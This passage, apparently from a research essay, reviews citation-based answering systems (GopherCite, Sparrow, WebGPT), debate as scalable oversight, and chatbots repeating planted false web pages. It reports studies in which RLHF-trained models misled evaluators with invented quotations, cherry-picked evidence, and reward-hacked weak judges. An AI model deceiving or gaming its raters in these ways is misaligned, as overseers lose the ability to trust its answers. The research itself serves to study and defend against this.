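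A later test suggests how much such things can matter. When another DeepMind team had raters assess GopherCite on the same 121 ELI5 questions with the same procedure, it scored 59% instead of 66.9%, or about ten fewer good answers. The two intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference, but the lower score is a reason not to rely on the higher one.

None of these scores measures how many answers were true. Menick and colleagues write on the blog that participants found GopherCite answered fact-seeking questions "correctly" about 80% of the time, which overstates what the raters had checked. When Filan asked Irving how many of the supported and plausible answers were correct, Irving thought false ones were infrequent but had no estimate.

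The researchers also asked raters which of two answers they preferred, counting a tie as half a point for each side. On Natural Questions, GopherCite scored 49.5% against the annotators' answers and evidence. On ELI5 it scored 42.9% against the top Reddit answers, give or take 7.4 points, so the human answers probably had a small advantage. For the ELI5 comparison, the researchers merged GopherCite's claim and quote into a single text that looked like a Reddit post. Many of the raters' choices depended on how an answer was organised, and GopherCite's claims were shorter on average than the Reddit answers.

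### Why more training did not always help

Reinforcement learning improved single answers by about ten points on both test sets. With reranking, however, the model with only supervised fine-tuning did better on Natural Questions, at 80.0% against 74.8%. That gap amounts to six questions and could be chance, but Nakano and colleagues had observed the same thing with WebGPT. On ELI5, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead at every number of samples.

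Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, so drawing many of them helped less. Suppose one model has an even chance of giving a good answer to each of ten questions, while another always succeeds on six and always fails on four. With one answer per question, the first model averages five good answers and the second gives six. With 64 answers per question, the first model will almost certainly produce at least one good answer to every question, and a perfect reward model would select it each time, for a score of ten, while the second model would still score six.

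Later work on other tasks has found this pattern too. In *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), reinforcement learning on programming problems raised a model's success rate when it had a few attempts but lowered it when it had many, and the model's answers also became less varied. In one comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 66.8% of problems within 256 attempts, slightly fewer than the 68.3% solved by the model it started from. A hybrid that adopted only some of the trained model's word choices, and kept more variety, solved 72.5%. These results are consistent with the loss of variety being the cause, but do not establish it. The experiments also counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, whereas GopherCite's reward model has to select the good answer.

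Another possible explanation is the training data. During reinforcement learning the model saw four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, because the researchers wanted to improve its longer explanations. It may have specialised in them. Menick and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two possibilities.

Sampling more answers can even make the results worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger sample makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's mistakes. That may be why, on ELI5, the model trained with reinforcement learning gave a smaller share of plausible answers as the number of samples grew. The size of the model that wrote the answers had a more consistent effect, and of the versions with 1.4, 7 and 280 billion parameters, the largest gave the best results.

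### Saying "I don't know"

GopherCite's model always generates an answer, but the system can still abstain. A reward model scores each answer, and if even the best score is below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know" instead. Changing the threshold does not require retraining. Raising it lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and should improve the quality of the remaining answers.

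In tests where GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions, slightly more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and 80% of its answers to ELI5 were supported and plausible. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability the model gave to its answer. However, a system that skips its hardest questions has an advantage over people who answered all of them, and Menick and colleagues did not test how well people would do if they could also decline.

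When GopherCite declines to answer some questions, it loses good answers as well as bad ones. Out of every 100 Natural Questions, it gave about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones when it attempted them all. When it attempted only 70, it gave about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it lost 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The trade-off was better on ELI5, where it lost 11 good answers and avoided 19 bad ones.

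Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If a good answer earns one point, a bad one loses one point and "I don't know" earns zero, abstaining raises the ELI5 score from 34 to 42 but lowers the Natural Questions score from 60 to 56. If a bad answer loses two points, abstaining raises both scores. The developer of a medical service would presumably choose a higher threshold for answering than the developer of a quiz game.

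How well this method works depends on the score used to decide which questions to decline. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) describes a more recent system in which a critic model scores the risk of relying on the retrieved evidence. On an adversarial test called Biased-NQ, declining the least certain 20% of questions raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%, and declining half raised it to 78.0%. Declining 20% lost about 3 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided 17 wrong ones. A standard model that scored passages by how well they matched the question gained little from declining, because it often assigned high confidence to misleading evidence.

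### From single questions to conversation: Sparrow

In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot that applied GopherCite's approach to conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of GopherCite's size. The researchers trained Sparrow to give evidence and to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human.

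Sparrow's conversation transcript includes turns for search queries and search results, alongside those of the user and the chatbot. The model reads the conversation so far before writing a query, so it can handle follow-up questions. In one example, a user who had been asking about the International Space Station asked "What do they do up there?", and Sparrow correctly took "they" to mean the astronauts.

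In Sparrow, a program sends the query to Google and cuts out up to 500 characters around the snippet it returns. The model reads this fragment before writing its reply, and the user sees the same fragment as evidence, although the model may still have answered from memory. This reverses GopherCite's order, in which the answer came before the quote. The drawback is that the model no longer picks out the best passage from a long page. Glaese and colleagues gave up that feature because the conversation and the instructions already took up much of the text the model could read at once.

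Sparrow also had to learn when evidence was appropriate, a problem that GopherCite avoided by always giving a quote. During training, raters chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without. Their choices taught a reward model to favour evidence for factual questions and to mark down evidence that was poor or unnecessary. In use, Sparrow writes eight replies, four from memory and four based on different search results, and returns the one with the highest value of

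$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar{r}}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

$r$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{r}$ is the average score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor is one half for a reply with an average score. The second factor averages over the rules and drops sharply if the reply clearly breaks one. Whether the user sees a source depends on which reply is selected.

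In about 90% of 631 turns, Sparrow and the raters agreed on whether to show evidence. In another 7%, the raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but they changed their minds in about half of these cases after reading the reply.

When Sparrow gave evidence for its answer to a factual question, raters found the reply supported and plausible 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues report a 90% interval of ±2.8 points, but their formula gives ±4.6 points for the 220 replies they tested. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presents 78% as the rate for factual questions in general. That is too high, because Sparrow gave evidence in only 84% of the turns that needed it. Multiplying the two rates gives about 66%.

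The 78% also does not show that Sparrow was better at this than GopherCite, because the two were tested on different questions. On GopherCite's own 121 ELI5 questions, a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54%, against 59% for GopherCite in the same test. The margins of error were more than 7 points, so neither was clearly ahead. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, even though it chose from only 4 answers per question and GopherCite chose from 16.

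Unlike GopherCite's developers, the Sparrow team made a rough check of correctness. They collected 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a version of Chinchilla that was only prompted and could not search. Some of the researchers then checked the factual claims. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports that 82% of Sparrow's replies were true or mostly true, compared with 63% of Chinchilla's. Counting only replies that were entirely true, the figures were 63% and 44%. Search probably helped, but Sparrow had also had much more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. The participants also weren't trying to elicit errors from Sparrow, and Glaese and colleagues write that anyone who tried could easily find them.

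Sparrow relied on one fragment per reply and often copied its wording. The team did not examine whether Sparrow's sources were trustworthy. According to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, DeepMind considered Sparrow a proof of concept and not ready for release. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said a private test version might appear in 2023, The Independent reported. The chatbot Google opened to the public that year was Bard.

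## Do citations make a model easier for people to supervise?

OpenAI presented WebGPT in December 2021, a month before LaMDA and three months before GopherCite. WebGPT answers questions by browsing the web and quoting what it finds. Nakano and colleagues included the quotes mainly to help raters, whose judgements they would use to train the model to be accurate.

### A browser made of text

WebGPT works with a text-only browser. At each step the model reads a summary that includes the question and part of the current page, and replies with one command. It can run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or go back. The summary is its only memory of earlier steps.

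Another command is "Quote", for which the model writes out a passage. If the passage appears on the current page, the program saves it with the page's title and domain name. When the model finishes browsing or reaches its command limit (100 in the tests), it receives the question and the saved quotes and writes an answer with numbered references. WebGPT collects its evidence before writing an answer, whereas GopherCite settled on an answer before picking its quote. WebGPT's sources are therefore more likely to have shaped its answer, although the model can still misstate them. According to Nakano and colleagues, its remaining fabrications are typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

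People used a version of the browser with buttons to record about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly on ELI5 questions, and the model learned to browse by imitating them. Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers, each with its own quotes, and around 16,000 of these comparisons went into training the reward model. The instructions asked for relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy references. Raters could record detailed judgements, but the training used only their overall verdict on which answer was better, which combined their opinion of the evidence with their opinion of the rest of the answer.

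The best version reranked 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred its choices to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning and no reranking, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little.

On ELI5 questions, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators should not score above 50%, so the raters' feedback probably explains the higher score. Against the top-voted Reddit answers, WebGPT won 69% of the time. For that comparison the developers removed the references, because Reddit answers seldom have any, and hired new raters with minimal instructions. These raters could not check the answers against the quotes, which is one reason Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful. Neither figure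 measures accuracy, and both would also rise if the model had merely learned to sound convincing.

### Judging support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues argued that quotes should make ratings more accurate and less noisy, because it is easier to judge whether a source supports an answer than whether the answer is true. For example, few raters know whether electric charge explains why touchscreens don't work with gloves on, an ELI5 question, and finding out could take a while. But most can tell whether a quoted paragraph contains the same explanation as the answer.

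Accuracy and noise are different problems, because developers can reduce noise by paying for more ratings, but that doesn't help if raters share the same mistake. If three raters are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three raters judge independently and each is right with probability $p = 0.8$, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If a misleading quote fools six raters out of ten, so that $p = 0.4$, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure. Asking raters whether the quote supports the claim should reduce ordinary confusion, but it offers no protection against a quote that is exact, supports the claim and misleads most readers.

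### The incentive to cherry-pick

Nakano and colleagues write that references are "far from a panacea", because their training rewards a model for cherry-picking the ones that raters will find convincing. For example, a page might report that several early studies linked red wine to healthier hearts, and then that larger studies found no such link. If a model quotes only the first sentence, the quote is accurate and supports a claim about early studies, but the rater doesn't see the second sentence. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation, because it also received only the chosen quote, not the rest of the page. Reranking adds to the selection for convincing evidence, because the system can choose the answer with the most persuasive evidence from 64 candidates.

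Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT. The model usually accepted the assumptions behind a question, and the question's stance seemed to influence its answer. Someone who asks why red wine is good for the heart may therefore get references that support the claim. They expected cherry-picking to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. Menick and colleagues likewise found that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

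### Training that made errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its errors harder for people to spot. The model answered reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages run to roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator then had three minutes, with the passage available, to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision or $1.50 for a wrong one. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students.

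The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots.

| Reward model learned from | Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | Evaluators' decisions that were wrong | 42.9 | 58.5 |
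| Judgements of arguments | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| General preferences | Evaluators' decisions that were wrong | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| General preferences | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7 | 70.2 |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training, but evaluators approved more of them. Guessing between the two options would have been wrong half the time, and after the first kind of training the evaluators did worse than that. They used the full three minutes both before and after, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect ratings, not from reinforcement learning itself.

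Some of the misleading arguments rested on evidence. In one, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing by presenting made-up statistics as quotations, and the statistics persuaded an evaluator. In others, it picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer, and these caused trouble even for evaluators who checked them against the passage. A check like WebGPT's "Quote" command would have stopped the invented quotations but not the real fragments.

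Llama 2 is small and old by current standards, and Wen and colleagues studied arguments in general rather than a system built to cite. The model also had no knowledge advantage over the evaluators. They were short of time, as paid raters often are, and that was enough to mislead them.

A more recent experiment shows the same effect with a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's opinion of each solution as the reward. The trained model started out slightly worse than its judge at the task but soon overtook it. After that, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The researchers could see this because the problems had known answers. A developer training a model this way on open questions would see only the rising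 approval.

### An opponent who can quote the rest

WebGPT and GopherCite both suggest debate as a remedy. Geoffrey Irving, later one of GopherCite's developers, had proposed it with two colleagues in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers before a less capable judge, and each is rewarded for winning. If one model quotes the sentence about early studies of red wine, the other can quote the sentence that follows. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

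*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tests debate with human debaters and judges. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. They argued about hard QuALITY questions on science-fiction stories that they had read and the judge had not. They could show the judge short extracts, which the software highlighted to confirm that they were exact. The paper compares debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Half of the time, this consultant had to argue for the wrong answer.

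Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the experts. They used a program to compare every quote with the story and mark it as verified or unverified, and told judges to trust only verified quotes.

| Experiment | Judge | Experts | Judge alone (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
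|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

A consultant defending a wrong answer with exact quotes is close to the worst case of a model that cherry-picks its citations. Human consultants in that position deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge got the answer wrong, this was partly because the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. Judges decided better in debates, even though debaters showed them less of the story than consultants did (3.5% against 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and has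 failed.

Debate made no difference when GPT-4 replaced the human experts in that experiment. GPT-4 used fewer quotes than people did and kept repeating them. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and judges were right 87% of the time when it did so as a consultant. More skilled experts therefore made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

Khan and colleagues tested that pattern by having the experts write several arguments and submit the most persuasive one. The judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but rose as debaters did. The consultant result supports Nakano and colleagues' objection fairly directly, because consultants gained approval at the expense of accuracy even though the judge knew which quotes were exact.

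The same experiment also supports the case for quotes. As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo did best when the experts could show it only quotes, worse when they could add arguments, and worst when they could use only arguments. Persuasive arguments helped the side that was wrong. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence, since otherwise the dishonest debater could invent a different story. So although citations need an opponent to challenge them, the debate still depends on exact quotes.

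### Where debate helped and where it did not

The judges in these experiments could not read the story, whereas a rater can open the cited page. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations, using language models as judges and debaters on nine kinds of task. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate gave better results than letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it could read the article. On tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics and general knowledge, debate improved little or not at all on the judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, though the researchers concede that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

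They also looked at a more realistic case, in which the expert argues for whichever answer it would itself give. When the expert argued alone, judges were just as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. When it faced an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also doubted some right ones. This is usually a good trade-off for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

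The newest experiments help explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a judge decided whether to approve the solution. In three of five pairings of models, the critic helped the judge approve fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critics in those pairings were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what they said. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough, which would mean the method needs much less computation.

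*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people's judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text to quote from. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who dealt with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is encouraging but modest, and part of it may be a drift back towards the 50% expected from guessing, since the debate group started below that level. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Results for language models as judges were mixed. When they were not given a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, a difference that could be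 due to chance.

None of these three experiments trained the debaters. The mathematics experiment with the weaker judge did, and Kenton and colleagues found that a critic made the judge harder to fool. The same model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and as critic it earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The critic thus closed

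$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling.

This worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs, the judge favoured longer text, so the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time. The limit solved this problem but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. Critics earn their reward by convincing the judge, so they too have an incentive to mislead.

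### When the model is more capable than the rater

Citing should keep some of its advantages as models improve. However capable the model is, a program can confirm that a quote is exact, which rules out the kind of invented evidence that deceived Wen and colleagues' evaluators. A rater who understands the quoted passage can still tell whether it supports the claim. When one passage settles a question, such as how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics, these two checks may be all the supervision a developer needs.

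It becomes much harder to notice what the model has left out. A rater with a few minutes may be able to read the cited page, but not the dozens of other pages that the model read and did not quote. On questions that depend on weighing many sources, a more capable model has more material to select from and is better at predicting what will persuade the rater. The results with consultants suggest that training on raters' approval would make its citations on such questions less trustworthy, even if every quote were exact.

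A critic can search for the missing evidence, and developers have good reason to use one. The experiments suggest that a critic will help if it judges answers better than the rater does and if the rater checks its objections, ideally against exact quotes that the critic provides. However, the most encouraging training result comes from mathematics, where a solution contains everything the judge needs to check it. It is still unclear whether a critic would also stop a model from cherry-picking web pages.

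## Is an answer supported by a source therefore true?

An answer can be false even when an exact quote supports it, because the quoted page may be wrong, a joke or a description of a novel. GopherCite's developers examined this problem with TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite common misconceptions. On this test, an answer is truthful if it describes the literal truth about the real world, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative.

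Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. Some raters saw each answer with its quote and decided whether it was supported and plausible. Others saw the answer without its quote, next to the dataset's own correct and incorrect answers, and decided whether it was truthful and informative. OpenAI separately tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA.

| System | Supported and plausible (%) | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
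|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotes | – | 31.0 | 82.2 | 21.2 |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3 | 22.4 | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | – | 75 | – | 54 |

On these questions, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were supported and plausible, but only 22.4% of its answers were truthful, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but false. That is more than six in ten of the answers that passed GopherCite's main test. The proportion should be much lower in ordinary use, because these questions are meant to trick people.

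Learning to quote sources did not make GopherCite more truthful than Gopher. Gopher scored higher for truthfulness, mostly because it gave more non-committal answers. About 10% of its answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's.

### Why GopherCite answered "wings"

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do this. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible.

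The raters were too generous about Red Bull, because the quote only shows what the slogan is. The quote about firemen is harder to fault, since it reads like a statement of fact and only the page title shows that it describes a novel. GopherCite's answer would have been true with the words "in *Fahrenheit 451*" added. The raters' comments suggest they knew such claims were not literally true, and Menick and colleagues think clearer guidance on these cases could reduce the problem.

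They also see a deeper cause in the format, which requires GopherCite to quote something. Probably no page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, because nobody needs to be told. A true denial would therefore have no quote to support it, while the false answer has one that a rater might accept. GopherCite did better on a misconception that someone had debunked. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article about the 10% myth.

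The argument is a little too strong for the Red Bull question, since a list of ingredients would support the answer "caffeine". But GopherCite sent the user's question to Google unchanged, and searching for a question worded like the slogan probably brings up pages about it.

### Why WebGPT scored higher

WebGPT was truthful more often than plain GPT-3, but less often than people. It may have done better than GopherCite partly because Nakano and colleagues told demonstrators and raters that answers needed trustworthy references, while GopherCite's developers passed pages to the model no matter where they came from.

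The two results are not strictly comparable. WebGPT's demonstrations included answers that dodged the question, whereas GopherCite always answered in this test. Evasive answers count as truthful, and 21% of WebGPT's answers were truthful but not informative. OpenAI also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished final sentence, which could have deleted errors as well as useful information. This left about 3% of answers empty, and those counted as truthful too. The two systems also had different underlying models, search methods and raters.

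The share of answers that were both truthful and informative is the fairer comparison, because evasive or empty answers don't count towards it. WebGPT still scored higher, at 54% against 22.2%. WebGPT's instructions about sources may have contributed, but neither team tested their effect separately.

### True claims that no short quote can support

A system that has to quote a source also has difficulty supporting many true claims. Some are negative, such as the earlier example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Others are statistical, such as Menick and colleagues' example that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". No passage in those articles can establish this, so the system would have a source to quote only if someone had published the count.

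Debate would help with negative claims, because an opponent can refute them with one counterexample. But a single plant article containing "foam" would not refute this claim, which allows up to 30% of plant articles to contain the word. To check it, someone would have to count the articles or examine a random sample, and the reader would have to trust the method.

Other claims follow from several pieces of evidence. To show that LaMDA's draft claim about Gascoigne and Miró was implausible, a system would need a source for each artist's dates and a sentence comparing them. WebGPT can combine quotes in this way, but GopherCite can't. The reader also has to check the reasoning, which may be wrong even if both quotes are right.

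### When sources disagree

On a contested question, a system can find an exact quote for either answer. Menick and colleagues warn that it may present one view as true when there is no consensus, or the majority's opinion as fact. They treat this as a special case of cherry-picking. They expect an opposing model to help somewhat by pointing out that a claim is contentious, but think an adequate solution will need research into society as well as technology.

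In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) use the question of whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. One page they found reports a large observational study in which people who consumed more artificial sweeteners had a 13% higher risk of cancer. Another points out that such a study could not prove that aspartame was the cause, and quotes industry representatives who call a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency misleading. A chatbot could cite the first page for a flat "yes" or the second for a flat "no". A better answer, which the sources would fully support, is that one large study found a higher risk but could not show the cause.

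Some apparent disagreements between sources arise because the question is ambiguous. One source says that coral snakes live in Africa, and another lists only places in the southern United States, but they describe different groups of snakes. Sources on whether Florida panthers are close to extinction differ partly because the population has recently grown. In both cases, a well-supported answer could still mislead a user who was asking about the other snakes or the panthers' current status.

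### Planted and false pages in 2026

GopherCite took a slogan literally, but people also publish false pages on purpose. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) recounts how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He made up the contest and put himself first. Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

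The experiment succeeded with a subject that hardly anyone had written about, so probably no page contradicted the claim. GopherCite had the same difficulty with Red Bull's wings. Germain expects AI to do well on questions such as what Plato's main ideas were, where many sources agree, and worse on product recommendations or local businesses. He also found more serious cases. One answer about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored content.

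A study of shopping questions gives some idea of how often chatbots pass on bad sources. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands, such as which websites were best for buying them. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers showed a risky site, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold imitations. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper.

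Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, puts the total at 6,795 answers. That is exactly 15 questions per brand for each of the three chatbots, so each probably answered equally often. If so, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. Results were worst for smaller brands and for some kinds of question, such as those about a brand's regional websites. A link offers little protection here, because a fake shop's own page will support the claim that it sells the brand.

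The fact-checking organisation Full Fact tests chatbots on false claims that are already spreading online. Since February 2026 its reporters have asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question shortly before publishing each fact check. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It did not say how many answers it had checked, so its figures don't give an error rate, and most of the errors concerned images or videos. But one answer from a Gemini model included the claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

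Full Fact asked the questions again after publishing its articles. Some models then gave correct answers and cited the fact checks, while others repeated the error. Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

A test of chatbots with web access was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

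The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their results did worse than both, although Google's AI Overview debunked most of the stories. News organisations and governments write about alleged bombings, so a chatbot can find pages that contradict the false story. According to a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

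### Why a list of approved sources is not enough

Wan and colleagues suggest limiting searches to a set of trustworthy sources. This would have kept out Germain's website and most fake shops. Menick and colleagues had already rejected the idea for GopherCite, because even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list would cover every claim that people ask about. A strict list would also exclude the only sources on many small businesses and local events.

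A list also treats reliability as a fixed property of a page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) argues that the same source can be appropriate for one question and inappropriate for another. Red Bull's website, for example, is an excellent source for the company's slogan but a poor one for the health effects of energy drinks. GopherCite's pages about Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451* were accurate about their subjects, so there would have been no reason to exclude them from a list.

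Sources can also be impersonated. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. *Le Point* would be on many lists of reliable publications, so the system would have to check that the story really came from the magazine.

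### How models weigh sources

Wan and colleagues tested what makes a model more likely to give the answer a web page supports. They collected controversial yes-or-no questions and used Google to find real web pages for each side. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded whether it answered yes or no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer matched the paragraph's. If a paragraph is paired with eight opposing paragraphs, each in both orders, and the model's answer matches it in 12 of the 16 trials, its win rate is 75%.

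For most of the models, the paragraphs that best matched the question won most often, and ease of reading made no difference. The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more neutral, generally had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that made a paragraph look more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, though they barely changed the content.

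The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. They did not see the pages' addresses or dates, so the experiment does not show how they would have judged text from a named publisher. A model's rating of how convincing a paragraph was also turned out to be a poor predictor of which side the model would take.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming a source. They gave 13 models with downloadable weights two conflicting facts about an invented person, building or other subject, such as two different dates of birth. The sources were invented too, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real newspapers. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of answer A:

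$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

Suppose a model choosing between two facts, A and B, gives A a probability of 0.50 when neither has a source. If that rises to 0.65 when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs B, the preference for the agency is 0.15. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

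This ranking is a sensible first guess, but repetition of the less credible source's claim could reverse it. Repetition should count only if the sources are independent. Suppose a source is three times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false. Two independent sources multiply the odds that the claim is true by nine, but a source and its copy multiply them by only three. A model that counts copies as separate evidence can be misled by anyone who publishes the same falsehood many times.

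Something similar may have happened with the hot dog record. When another journalist published a rival ranking, the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was untrue.

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further fine-tuning, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. They studied fairly small models choosing between two answers, so commercial chatbots may behave differently. Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although the text gave no way to tell which fact was right.

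### What developers do about unreliable sources

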